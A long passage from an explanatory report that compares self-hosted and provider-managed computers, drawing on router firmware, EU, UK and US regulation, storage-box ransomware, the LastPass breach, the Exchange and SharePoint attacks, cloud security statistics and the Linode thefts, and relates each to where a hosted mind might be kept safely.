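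Automatic updating doesn't help when the maker writes no patch, and it can also deliver malicious firmware. A well-designed router installs only firmware with a valid digital signature, which the maker creates with a secret key. Someone who stole the key, or who changed the firmware before the maker signed it, could send malicious software that every router would accept. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) warns that real cases have repeatedly exposed serious risks in update delivery. Makers also release faulty updates by mistake, and *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) cites annual surveys in which faulty updates were fairly common in some industries.

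Makers can limit the damage from a bad update. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) recommends that devices check signatures and be able to recover from a failed update. A maker can also release an update over several days and stop if the first routers fail, but this catches only problems that someone notices quickly. Malicious firmware could behave normally until it had reached every router, and an update that subtly altered a mind could spread through a provider's customers in the same way.

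A valid signature proves only that the firmware came from the maker. In August 2026 the security company VulnCheck announced that it had found two hidden programs in routers made by the Chinese company ZBT, each of which let outsiders take full control. VulnCheck had bought one of the routers, sold under another brand name, from a US supplier for $88. The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's notices listed no fixed firmware. VulnCheck found one of the programs reachable on only 203 machines, but the other contacts its controller from inside the home, so an internet scan would not find it.

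### Moving the duty to makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of connected products, including routers. It became law in December 2024 but takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and the full product rules follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) says the first report is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer finding out. Greenbone, which sells security software, cites an industry survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act.

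From December 2027, new products must come with secure default settings and receive security updates, automatically where applicable. *A Mapping Analysis* adds that owners must be able to opt out of automatic updates or postpone them, and that manufacturers should deliver security patches separately from new features where they can. Both rules would help a self-hosted mind, which might want to choose when it restarts and to accept as few changes to its machine as possible.

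The act requires at least five years of support for most products, so a router kept for ten years could go without patches for half that time. It also does little about routers already in people's homes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that products sold before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. The duty to report covers these older products, even after support has ended, but the duty to fix flaws does not. A manufacturer could therefore learn in 2028 that criminals are breaking into one of its old routers, report this on time, and legally leave the flaw unfixed.

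The United Kingdom's rules are narrower and came earlier. Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has barred manufacturers from selling connected products with a shared or easily guessed default password. Manufacturers must also say how to report a flaw to them and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The password ban would have stopped the original Mirai on new devices, and the update disclosure gives buyers a date to look up. The Act sets no minimum length of support, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one.

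The United States has focused on where routers are made. On 23 March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made consumer routers to a list of equipment it considers a threat to national security. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026) explains that new foreign models can no longer get the approval they need for sale, while existing approvals remain valid. Companies can apply for an exemption by disclosing their owners and suppliers, among other things. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* that ASUS has an exemption until March 2028, but TP-Link had none by September. The measure might keep out a router like ZBT's, but it doesn't require manufacturers to patch routers they have already sold.

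The FCC's listing of foreign-made routers could even have prevented manufacturers from patching them, because FCC rules generally forbid changes to listed equipment and a security update counts as a change. The agency therefore issued a waiver on the same day, and in May it extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026). The office plans to recommend that the FCC consider making the exception permanent. Otherwise, once the waiver expires, manufacturers would no longer be allowed to patch foreign-made routers already in American homes.

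## Personal servers and storage boxes kept at home

A storage box is a small computer with large disks, which a household connects to its router and fills with photographs, documents and backups of other computers. Losing one can do much more harm than a broken router, which means some expense and perhaps a few days offline. Some people also run their own server for files, calendars or passwords. Storage boxes and personal servers are more like a self-hosted mind than anything else people keep at home today, because their owners care about what is on them and have a reason to protect it.

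### The drives that went blank

In June 2021, owners of the My Book Live, a storage box made by the US company Western Digital, began to find their boxes empty. Information Age quotes the first person to complain on the company's support forum, whose nearly full two-terabyte drive had "worked fine for years" and now held only empty folders. The thread soon had nearly 1,000 replies. Some people had lost years of files, and the logs on their drives recorded a factory reset.

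Western Digital urged owners to disconnect the drives from the internet. At first it blamed a flaw that two researchers had found in 2018, according to The Record's *Western Digital blames 2018 bug for mass-wiping attacks on old NAS devices*. The flaw let outsiders run any command on a drive with remote access switched on, and Krebs on Security (2021) warned that they needed only the drive's internet address. Western Digital never fixed the flaw because it had stopped supporting the My Book Live in 2015, as Zeus News explains.

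A second flaw became known five days after the first complaints. Western Digital's *Recommended Security Measures for WD My Book Live* (2021) traces it to April 2011, when the company reorganised the drive's software and moved the password checks into one file. Its programmers switched off the old check on the factory reset but forgot to add the new one. From then on, anyone who could connect to the drive could erase it without a password. The company released its last update four years later without noticing the mistake, so even a drive with every update installed still had both flaws.

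The attackers' motive is unclear. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, found that someone had used the 2018 flaw to add drives to a botnet and had then set a password to keep others out. HotHardware's *Alarming Western Digital My Book Live Hack* suggests that rival attackers may have been fighting over the drives. But Western Digital found cases in which both flaws had been exploited on one drive from the same internet address, first to install software and later to reset the drive, which doesn't fit a fight between two groups.

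In either case, the attackers don't seem to have cared whose files they were erasing. A botnet operator who had finished with a machine could delete a mind stored on it with as little concern. Western Digital offered its customers a data recovery service and a trade-in for a newer model. A second copy stored elsewhere would have helped more, though some customers had presumably bought the drive as their backup.

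### DeadBolt

QNAP, another maker of storage boxes, was still supporting its products when criminals began attacking them with DeadBolt in January 2022. DeadBolt is ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. It encrypted particular backup folders and replaced the box's settings page with a ransom note. These notes were visible over the internet, and Censys used them to count the infected boxes.

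| Date in 2022 | Infected boxes | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 4,988 | Peak of the first wave |
| 31 January | 920 | A few days after QNAP forced an update |
| 19 March | 1,146 | Attackers had returned |
| 9 July | 2,144 | Just before the summer waves |
| 15 July | 7,783 | Six days later |
| 1 September | 7,748 | Just before the largest wave |
| 4 September | 19,029 | Attackers were using a newly discovered flaw |

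The March figure comes from Hilt, Leverett and Mercês, who also note that DeadBolt had spread to Asustor boxes in the meantime. The summer figures are from Censys (2022).

About 130,000 QNAP devices were visible on the internet in January, according to Censys' *Deadbolt Ransomware is Back*, so the first wave hit roughly 4% of them. If the total was similar in September, the largest wave had reached about one in seven. Both shares exclude boxes kept off the internet, which DeadBolt could not attack in this way.

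The criminals demanded about $900 from each victim. They also offered to sell QNAP a master key that would unlock every customer's files for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.8 million. Censys' *The QNapping of QNAP Devices* (2022) mentions fears that the key was fake.

QNAP published a patch in January. Vumetric's *QNAP force-installs update after DeadBolt ransomware hits 3,600 devices* (2022) reports that the company pushed it even to boxes whose owners had turned off automatic updates, a step that Sophos, a security company, called unusual. The number of infected boxes fell by four fifths in five days and later dropped below 300.

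Part of this fall is misleading, because Censys was counting ransom notes and the update reportedly removed them. A box full of encrypted files could therefore disappear from the figures. But the update also removed the ransomware itself, and the count stayed low for several weeks, so the update probably protected many people who would otherwise have lost their files.

Many owners were still furious, according to Dissent's (2022) *QNAP users angry after NAS drives are updated to combat DeadBolt ransomware*. Some had practical reasons. ITPro's *QNAP NAS devices face fresh Deadbolt ransomware attack* reports that the update broke some connections between storage boxes and other computers. It also caused problems for victims who had already paid the ransom, because it removed the attackers' page from their boxes.

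The episode showed that QNAP could change the software on a box against its owner's explicit instructions. If a mind's machine had no channel for forced updates, nobody could misuse that channel, but the mind or its owner would have to install every patch in time.

In September, even that would not have been enough, because the attackers used a zero-day flaw in QNAP's photo program. By the time QNAP announced a fix on 3 September, Censys had already counted more than 18,000 infected boxes. Keeping a box off the internet would have protected its files, but the owner could not have reached them from elsewhere.

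### Who runs their own server

Storage boxes are ready-made products, and their buyers may know little about computers. One might expect people who set up their own servers to do better. To estimate how many such people there are, Gröber, Lenau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,505 people in the United States in 2022 for *Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds*. The sample matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and they classed 124 respondents as private self-hosters.

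After weighting, the survey estimated that 8.4% of the population self-hosts. The researchers treat this as an upper limit, because everyone in the sample had internet access and used an online survey site. The figure also includes people who rent a server and maintain it themselves, so the share who keep a machine at home is smaller. Men were about five times as likely as women to self-host.

About half of the self-hosters ran a website. Only 18% stored files on their own server and 16% kept passwords there, the uses closest to entrusting it with a mind. Most self-hosters also used a provider, with 92% using Google Drive, compared with 79% of everyone else.

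In a follow-up survey of 589 people from the same sample, the researchers compared self-hosters with others of similar age, sex and ethnicity. When asked directly whether they self-hosted, a quarter of the people classed as non-self-hosters said yes, and 32 of the 112 classed as self-hosters said no, which makes the 8.4% estimate less certain. The researchers compared only the people whose answers matched their classification, about 80 self-hosters and 355 others.

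The self-hosters were more interested in technology than the others, rated their server skills more highly and were more likely to have a background in information technology. They also saw themselves more as people who make things. But they were no more worried about privacy or security, and they scored lower on perseverance, which the survey measured with statements such as "I am diligent".

Gröber and colleagues had expected the opposite result on perseverance. They suggest that self-hosters may find it easier to drop goals that aren't worth pursuing, which might be useful in a field that changes quickly. That trait would be less welcome in someone who had to keep another person's mind running for decades. However, the result comes from a short questionnaire and doesn't show how these people treated their servers.

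### How well they look after it

*To Cloud or not to Cloud* (Gröber, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, did examine how people maintain their servers. The researchers surveyed 994 users of Nextcloud, a free program for running one's own version of services such as Dropbox. They then interviewed 41 people at length, of whom 17 ran a server for private use and the rest for a business or a non-profit organisation. They recruited mainly through Nextcloud's newsletter, so the participants were probably more committed than the average self-hoster. Nearly all of the 17 private users had studied or taught themselves information technology, and 14 worked in a related job.

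Some of the people interviewed updated on a fixed schedule, installed urgent security patches at once, saved a snapshot before each update in case it failed, and checked online forums for reports of trouble. Several had adopted these habits after losing data or time to a bad update. Others updated when they happened to remember or saw a notice.

People with more technical knowledge did not always take better care of their servers. A professor of computer science had never updated the operating system he installed on a crisis line's server. A humanities teacher with little technical knowledge knew that his maintenance was poor and described himself as "slightly on a wing and a prayer". He also believed that his server was safe because it ran Linux and ransomware usually attacks Microsoft's software, but the DeadBolt ransomware encrypted thousands of QNAP's storage boxes, which also run Linux.

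Many of those interviewed felt secure because they had backups, but this confidence was often misplaced. Some of them did not make backups regularly, and a few used backups to justify weak security elsewhere. Relying on backups is partly reasonable for ordinary files, since a good backup would have let DeadBolt's victims restore theirs, but it would not help a mind that someone had copied.

Some people with a strong motive to self-host lacked the skill to do it. A German defence lawyer thought it unacceptable to store his clients' files with a large provider, but he could not run a server alone. He relied on a client he was defending against computer crime charges, whose own systems the police had failed to break into. The lawyer admitted that he had to let this man "very deep" into his system, which gave someone with no employer supervising him access similar to that of a provider's employees.

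So skilled, motivated owners keep their home servers more secure than neglected devices, but less secure than professionally run servers. It is unclear how much skill and motive help, because neither study compared how often intruders got into self-hosted and hosted servers.

### One person on call

In the Nextcloud survey, 87% of private users ran their server alone, and only a third of those had any background in security. Gröber and colleagues observe that there is virtually nobody to stop or warn such people when they make a mistake. Most said they were concerned about security, so the lack of a colleague was a bigger problem than indifference.

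A lone administrator also has no one to cover for them when they sleep, travel or fall ill. DeadBolt's largest wave began on a Friday, and the number of infected boxes had more than doubled by Sunday. Someone away that weekend could have come home to encrypted files. One interviewee's firewall, a device that blocks unwanted connections, broke while he was abroad and locked him out of his own server. A teammate might have been able to restart it.

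Many people set up a server because they enjoy the challenge, but they may lose interest long before the server stops needing updates. Some interviewees already struggled to keep up with Nextcloud's frequent releases. A mind that maintained its own machine would have a much stronger reason to continue, since its life would depend on the work. But it could not run while the machine restarted, so it would still need someone else with access to the machine in case an update failed at that point.

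About 60% of the business servers in the survey also had a single administrator, so working in an organisation doesn't guarantee help. A large provider can afford a team that works in shifts, which is an advantage as long as someone on the team responds to alarms.

### A home media server and the LastPass breach

LastPass is a provider that stores its customers' passwords. In August 2022 attackers got into its backups through an employee's home computer. The company's UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £1.2 million and described the events in its *Penalty Notice* (2025).

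The attackers first got into a developer's company laptop and copied some of LastPass's source code, which contained an encrypted key to the backups. To use it, they also needed the key to decrypt it and an access key for the Amazon storage service that held the backups. LastPass thought the encrypted key was still safe because the key to decrypt it was stored only in the password vaults of four senior engineers.

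One of the four engineers opened the work vault on a home desktop that also ran Plex, a program for streaming films and music from one's own computer. The attackers exploited a flaw in Plex to install a program that recorded the master password as the engineer typed it. They got past the second login check with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked their device as one LastPass already trusted. The vault contained both secrets they needed.

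Plex had released a patch for the flaw in May 2020, more than two years before the LastPass breach. According to The Hacker News (2023), Plex said that the engineer had never installed it and was about 75 versions behind. The engineer's job was to run servers, and LastPass trusted him or her with some of its most sensitive keys. The copy of Plex was for personal use, which may be why nobody at LastPass checked it.

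LastPass responded to the first break-in by replacing its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the attackers still had access to the engineer's vault and exported its contents on 20 August. They kept copying data until 22 September. On 15 October, Amazon's monitoring system sent an alert about further suspicious activity to a mailing list that included only one LastPass employee. The others on the list worked for a sister company. There was confusion over who should deal with the alert, and LastPass's security team did not hear of it for 18 days.

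The attackers who breached LastPass took the email addresses of about 1.6 million UK customers and the encrypted vaults of 1.2 million. LastPass had no copy of the customers' master passwords, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the vaults' encrypted contents. But someone who has a copy of a vault can keep guessing its master password for years, and changing the password later does not protect the stolen copy. Researchers have since linked a series of large cryptocurrency thefts to the breach, according to TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass*. A stolen encrypted backup of a mind would carry the same risk for as long as the thief kept it.

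The regulator blamed LastPass for letting senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices and use one master password for both work and private accounts. The company banned the shared password in May 2023 and finished giving all employees company-owned mobile devices in December 2024. Customers could hardly have discovered the problem beforehand. LastPass held a recognised security certificate during this period, and the certificate's standard required a policy on employees' devices.

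## The same Microsoft software run by its customers and by Microsoft

Microsoft sells its mail program, Exchange, and its document-sharing program, SharePoint, in two forms. An organisation can run Exchange Server or SharePoint Server on premises, meaning on a machine it maintains itself, or subscribe to Exchange Online or SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs and patches. Since 2021 attackers have repeatedly broken into customers' own servers through flaws in these programs, while Microsoft's hosted versions have mostly escaped these break-ins. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of self-hosting and managed hosting, because one company wrote both versions and customers keep the same kinds of mail and documents on them.

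### Exchange in early 2021

On 5 January 2021 the security testing company DEVCORE told Microsoft about flaws in Exchange Server. Combined with two other flaws, these let an outsider take over any server reachable over the internet without a password. According to a timeline by Krebs on Security (2021), another security company, Volexity, traced attacks back to 3 January, two days before DEVCORE's report.

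On 2 February, Volexity warned Microsoft about the attacks. Microsoft planned to release a patch on 9 March with its regular monthly updates. The attackers had been attacking selected targets, but around 26 February they began scanning the whole internet and planting backdoors on vulnerable servers. Microsoft released the patch on 2 March, a week early. By then, its customers had been exposed to the attack for two months without a warning from Microsoft.

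RiskIQ, a company that scans the internet, helped Microsoft count the servers that were still vulnerable.

| Date in March 2021 | Vulnerable Exchange servers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Nearly 400,000 (all known servers; no patch yet) |
| 9 March | Just over 100,000 |
| 12 March | About 82,000 |
| Around 16 March | About 69,500 |
| 22 March | About 30,000 |

The first three figures come from Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021), the fourth from SearchSecurity, and the last from the journalist Catalin Cimpanu. In that last figure, servers with a temporary fix count as safe.

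The number of vulnerable servers fell by about three quarters in the first week after the patch, which was unusually fast for Exchange. When a similarly dangerous flaw became public in 2020, owners had patched only 39% of servers eight months later, according to Cimpanu. Warner (2021) reports that scans by the security company Rapid7 found 31,000 servers that had not been patched since 2012 and 800 that had never been patched. In 2021, news coverage alerted owners to the flaw, and Microsoft released a one-click tool after the White House pressed it to make the repair easier. Owners would presumably have taken much longer to patch a flaw that attracted less attention.

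Other counts of vulnerable servers are higher. Shadowserver's *Exchange Scanning #5* (2021) reports 86,138 vulnerable addresses between 16 and 23 March. Shadowserver, a non-profit that looks for compromised machines, tested servers by name as well as by address, so it found some that ordinary scans miss. The figure also includes servers that their owners patched during that week.

### Break-ins before the patch

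Intruders usually left a backdoor on the server, a small file that let them send it commands later. Shadowserver's *HAFNIUM Exchange Victims* (2021), named after the group that Microsoft blamed for the first attacks, lists more than 68,500 addresses that attackers targeted between 26 February and 3 March. Shadowserver was highly certain that attackers had broken into 8,911 of these and thought they had very likely broken into the rest.

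If Microsoft's count of 400,000 servers is right, attackers entered between 2% and 17% of them at about the time the patch came out. The number they entered before the patch is harder to estimate. An investigator told SC Media that someone seemed to have tested servers on 27 and 28 February and then used a script to plant the backdoors on 2 and 3 March. It was unclear whether the script started before or after Microsoft announced the patch.

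Some break-ins certainly happened before the patch. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021) identifies five groups that used the flaws between 28 February and the patch's release, so they can't have worked out the attack by studying the patch. DEVCORE had sent Microsoft a working attack in confidence, and Microsoft investigated whether it had reached these groups. ESET, which sells security software, concluded that once attacks become this widespread it is "very hard, if not impossible, to patch in time". An intruder could have copied a mind on one of these servers before its owner had any way to prevent it.

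Nobody knows the number of victims. On 5 March, Krebs on Security reported backdoors at 30,000 American organisations and hundreds of thousands worldwide. Shadowserver's scans over two weeks in March found them at about 87,000 addresses, some of which were probably researchers' decoys. Scans miss servers that their owners have already cleaned, but "hundreds of thousands" would mean at least half of all Exchange servers, so Shadowserver's lower figure seems more credible.

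### The FBI's clean-up

A patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. In mid-March Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found more than 5,500 patched servers that still had a backdoor. Their owners may well have thought the patch had solved the problem.

In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove some of the remaining backdoors itself. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*, the FBI copied each backdoor and then sent a command through it that made the server delete the file. It removed one early hacking group's backdoors from hundreds of computers in the United States. Those files had a different name and location on each server, which made them harder for owners to find.

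The FBI did not patch the servers or look for anything else that intruders had installed, so another group could have broken in the next day. SearchSecurity's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* points out that the FBI acted without the owners' knowledge or consent. Afterwards, it emailed the owners or asked their internet providers to notify them.

The intervention was narrow and probably helpful, and many of the owners had already had six weeks to act. But if a mind had been running on one of these machines, it would have learned by email that government agents had sent commands to the computer keeping it alive, through an opening that criminals or spies had made.

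### SharePoint in July 2025

The SharePoint attacks of 2025 followed a similar course but moved faster. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July. Microsoft issued a patch early that month, but attackers soon found a way around it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so owners who had installed it at once were still exposed. Microsoft released a second patch on 21 July.

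Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* places the first large wave of attacks on 17 July, four days before the second patch. Eye Security, a Dutch company that monitors its customers' computers, discovered the attacks the following evening while investigating an alert. Microsoft linked them to three groups based in China, one of which began installing ransomware on 18 July. ESET's *ToolShell* describes a wider mix of attackers, from petty criminals to state-backed groups. Microsoft again said its hosted service was not affected.

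Between 18 and 23 July, Eye Security scanned more than 27,000 SharePoint servers and confirmed that intruders had compromised 396 systems, about 1.5% of those scanned, at 145 organisations. Governments accounted for 30% of the confirmed infections and education for 13%, according to Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025). The true share of compromised systems may have been higher, because the scan could find only intruders who had left recognisable traces. The number of servers at risk is also uncertain, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that Shadowserver counted 10,700 exposed to the internet, fewer than Eye Security scanned.

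Infections continued to rise after the emergency patch. Intruders had stolen secret keys that SharePoint servers use to check whether data is genuine, and could use them to return after the owner had patched the flaw. Microsoft therefore told owners to patch the server, replace the keys and restart the web software. Eye Security, which sells monitoring for intruders, advised that a patch is not enough without such monitoring, and the stolen keys support its point.

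### The attacks of 2026

Attacks on customers' SharePoint servers became frequent in 2026. By late July attackers were exploiting five flaws that Microsoft had fixed since April, according to *Critical Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026), a warning from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions.

Owners were slow to patch the April flaw, although attackers were already using it. SC Media's *Actively exploited SharePoint spoofing bug continues to threaten over 1,300 instances* reports that fewer than 200 servers had received the fix after about a week. Scroxton's (2026) *US cyber agency warns over forgotten SharePoint flaw* explains that another flaw was harder for owners to know about because Microsoft had mistakenly left it out of its May security bulletin.

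On 14 May Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Exchange Server that attackers were already exploiting, and at first it could offer only a workaround, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Warns of Exchange Server Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild*. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Exchange Server Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that Exchange Online did not have this flaw.

In July, Microsoft fixed two SharePoint flaws that let outsiders run their own programs on a server. Attackers were already using one of them. Censys' *July 17 Advisory* (2026) mentions that Microsoft had also patched SharePoint Online, the version it hosts, and that customers of that version needed to do nothing. Although Microsoft named only the on-premises editions as affected, the patch suggests that the hosted version shared at least some of the faulty code. If so, subscribers were safe because Microsoft installed the fix for them,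 though it isn't clear whether anyone had attacked the hosted version first.

Some customer-run servers were breached even though professional staff ran them. In August the Swiss government disconnected SharePoint servers run by its own computing office after intruders had reached hundreds of accounts. TechRadar's *Swiss government says SharePoint-linked data breach affected hundreds of accounts* reports that investigators suspected the intruders had used the recent SharePoint flaws, and that the government did not believe the servers held confidential data. Attacks on another SharePoint flaw began that month, according to Jones's *Researchers warn about chained SharePoint sequence* (2026). In September the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a further SharePoint flaw to its list of flaws under attack, according to The Hacker News' *SharePoint RCE and MikroTik RouterOS Flaws Actively Exploited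 in the Wild* (2026).

Microsoft's hosted services also had security problems. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-48579* (2026) describes a critical flaw in Exchange Online that could have let an outsider read information without logging in. Microsoft fixed it, and there was no known attack. The Hacker News' *TeamFiltration Campaign Compromises Seven Microsoft 365 Accounts Using Default Passwords* (2026) covers attempts on more than 5,700 hosted accounts at 28 organisations. The attackers got into seven accounts, all of which still had default passwords. Mirai had broken into cameras the same way ten years earlier, and Microsoft's patching could not prevent this kind of break-in.

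### Why the hosted versions escaped

Microsoft did not explain in its 2021 and 2025 warnings why the hosted versions were unaffected, so the reasons are partly guesswork. They matter because a self-hosting owner could copy some of what protected the hosted versions, but not all of it.

The hosted programs may have contained different code. This is quite likely for Exchange in 2021. Microsoft's *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) notes that the 2003 and 2007 versions of Exchange Server also seemed to be free of the flaws. Microsoft no longer supported those versions, so diligent maintenance had not protected them. If Exchange Online was unaffected for the same reason, the episode is little evidence about managed hosting, and the next flaw could just as easily be in the hosted version alone, as the one in June 2026 was.

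Faster patching is the best explanation for what happened in July 2026. Microsoft can install a fix on its own servers as soon as it has one, without waiting for hundreds of thousands of owners to read a bulletin. It also hears about flaws before its customers do. In 2021 it knew about the Exchange flaws for eight weeks before telling them, and could have used that time to protect its own service, though there is no evidence that it needed to.

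Microsoft has that head start because it makes the software. Another company that ran Exchange or SharePoint for its customers would have to wait for the patch. In Eye Security's SharePoint figures, 9% of infections were at companies that sell online software and 4% at telecommunications companies, so running computers for others did not guarantee safety. A mind would get the earliest protection from a provider that had written the emulation software, but it would then depend on a single company for both its software and its machine.

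Microsoft also has staff who watch its servers at all hours. Readers of Krebs on Security suggested that attackers who knew of a secret flaw would avoid Microsoft's own service, because Microsoft would notice and fix the flaw for everyone. That is plausible for the careful attacks of January 2021 but not for the mass attacks at the end of February, when the attackers had stopped trying to hide. Owners who host their own servers can buy monitoring too, and Volexity and Eye Security discovered these attacks because they were watching customers' servers.

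Finally, the hosted versions may have been harder to reach. One reader suggested that Exchange Online sent anonymous visitors to a separate login service before they could reach the mail program. An owner can do something similar by putting a server behind a private connection that requires a login. Microsoft recommended this in 2025 to anyone who could not protect or disconnect their SharePoint server. ESET and CERT-EU advise against exposing such servers directly to the internet. The extra login is inconvenient, but it is probably the easiest of these protections to set up at home.

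The physical location of the server seems to matter much less. Censys found in July 2026 that, of the exposed SharePoint servers that customers maintained themselves, the largest group was in Microsoft's data centres and the second largest in Amazon's. Someone who moved a mind from a home computer to a rented server but maintained it as before would get a locked building and better power supplies, but would not get patches installed any faster.

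### Limits of the comparison

Customers choose whether to run Exchange themselves or use Exchange Online, so the two groups may differ in ways that affect how often they are broken into. Microsoft described on-premises Exchange servers as most common among small and medium-sized businesses, some of which had no one to maintain them. Other organisations, such as governments, keep their own servers because they have secrets to protect, and those secrets attract skilled attackers. Poor maintenance and skilled attackers would both raise the number of break-ins on premises even if the arrangement itself made no difference. A careful owner who moved to Exchange Online might therefore gain much less security than the raw figures would lead one to expect.

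Customers can leave their own Exchange servers unpatched for years. In April 2026 Trend Micro described a group, which it considers aligned with China's interests, that was still breaking into government and infrastructure organisations through Exchange flaws that had long had patches. Moving to the hosted version doesn't always end the exposure, because many organisations that moved their mail to Microsoft kept an old Exchange server for managing accounts. In 2021 Microsoft told them to patch that server too.

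The cases are also a biased sample, because each began with a flaw in the on-premises software. An opinion article in Security Magazine notes that flaws in hosted services often receive no public reference number, which makes them harder for criminals to find. The lack of a number also makes these flaws harder to count. Microsoft's hosted mail has had serious break-ins by other routes, including one that used a stolen signing key, which no customer could have patched against.

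On-premises SharePoint servers have been broken into far more often than their share of installations would suggest. Censys counted about 334,000 SharePoint sites in July 2026, almost all of them hosted by Microsoft, and only about 1,500 machines running the on-premises editions. ThaiCERT's *Attempts Detected to Exploit Microsoft SharePoint by Chaining Two Vulnerabilities* gives a Shadowserver figure of over 8,700 exposed servers in August. On either count, all the known break-ins through SharePoint flaws described here were on a small minority of installations. The difference is too large to dismiss, though it must be partly due to which customers choose to run their own servers.

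### Broader statistics

Studies of many organisations and kinds of software avoid relying on one company's products. Their results conflict, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert Logic | Security incidents per customer over 18 months | Public cloud 405; on premises 612; hosted private cloud 684; a mixture 977 |
| Cyentia | Machines on blacklists | 13 times as likely on premises |
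| Cyentia | High-risk exposures on valuable machines | Over twice as likely in the cloud |
| Cyentia | Exposure rates at different cloud providers | 144-fold difference between best and worst |

BetaNews' *On-premises workloads have more security incidents than those in the public cloud* summarises the Alert Logic figures from 2017. Customers with their own machines had 51% more incidents than those in the public cloud, where many customers share a provider's equipment. But customers with a hosted private cloud, where a provider reserves equipment for one customer, had even more, so the figures don't show that handing machines to a provider reduces attacks.

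The figures count incidents flagged by Alert Logic's detection system, not break-ins. CIO Insight's *Web Apps Are the Most Vulnerable to Breaches* (2017) breaks the incidents down into attacks on web programs (75%), password guessing (16%), and smaller categories such as scanning. Many of these attempts presumably failed. The figures are also averages per customer, and customers with more machines tend to set off more alerts, which probably helps to explain why those with a mixture of arrangements had the highest average. Alert Logic sold security for cloud customers, so the headline result suited its business.

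Cyentia's *Cloud Risk Surface Report* is much larger, covering 18,000 organisations and five million machines. Cyentia, a research company, produced it with RiskRecon, a Mastercard business that sells ratings of companies' security. Blacklists record internet addresses that have shown signs of malicious activity, such as sending spam. The 13-fold difference in blacklisting therefore suggests that on-premises machines are more often infected. But an office's servers may share an address or a network with employees' laptops, and one infected laptop could get that address blacklisted. Cloud servers usually don't share an address or a network with laptops, so the comparison probably makes on-premises servers look worse than they are.

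Cloud machines have more high-risk exposures. An exposure is a weakness visible from outside, such as a service with a serious flaw, whether or not an attacker has used it. Cyentia blames complacency among cloud customers, who may assume that the provider is handling security work that is actually their own responsibility. This agrees with the NSA's view that customers' own mistakes cause many cloud breaches. Cloud machines can have more visible weaknesses and still show fewer signs of infection, especially if the provider stops some attacks before they succeed.

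The 144-fold spread between providers is far larger than either difference between cloud and premises. A customer who moves to the cloud could end up much safer or much less safe, depending on the provider. Part of the spread must come from the customers, since a provider with cheap machines and few checks is likely to attract careless ones. Organisations that used only one cloud had four times the exposure rate of those that used four. Those with four are probably bigger and have more security staff, so the difference doesn't show that using more providers makes machines safer.

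None of these studies measured the likelihood of compromise. Insurers are well placed to measure it because they know how many customers they cover and how much they have paid out. However, their records would miss any intrusion that nobody noticed or claimed for.

Cyentia's most useful finding for a self-hosted mind may be that midsize companies operated more safely in the cloud, while larger ones tended to manage their own machines better. That fits the Exchange attacks, in which small and medium-sized businesses with few technical staff faced a flaw that state-backed groups were exploiting. If the pattern continues below midsize companies, a household would gain even more from a provider, as long as it avoided the worst ones in the 144-fold range.

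## Breaches at hosting companies and cloud providers

A customer who lets a provider do the maintenance also depends on the provider's own security. An intruder who gets into the provider's management system can enter machines that have no flaw of their own, and the customer usually could not have prevented it by patching. Intruders have used such access to rob a few chosen customers, and in one case to destroy almost everything a provider held.

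### Linode and the bitcoin thefts

Linode rents out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers even though many of them run on one physical computer. In 2012 Linode's customers used a website called the Linode Manager to set up and restart their machines. Some customers ran bitcoin businesses and kept enough coins on their machines for daily trading.

On 1 March 2012 someone broke into Linode's customer support system. IEEE Spectrum's *Thousands of Bitcoins stolen in a hack on Linode* explains that the thief used support privileges to find customers with bitcoin wallets. The thief then entered their Linode Manager accounts, restarted their machines and changed the root passwords, which give complete control of the machines. According to *Linode*, a short history of the attack, the password reset was a normal maintenance feature, so the thief didn't need a flaw in the customers'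 own software.

How the thief got into the support system is less clear. Softpedia's *More Than 13 000 Bitcoins Stolen in Linode Hack* quotes a public statement in which Linode mentions compromised credentials, while the other two accounts describe a weakness in Linode's software that the company never specified. In *linode.com hacked?*, a mailing-list user called stuxnet (2012) posted a message from Linode telling one victim that it was discussing policy changes to stop this happening again.

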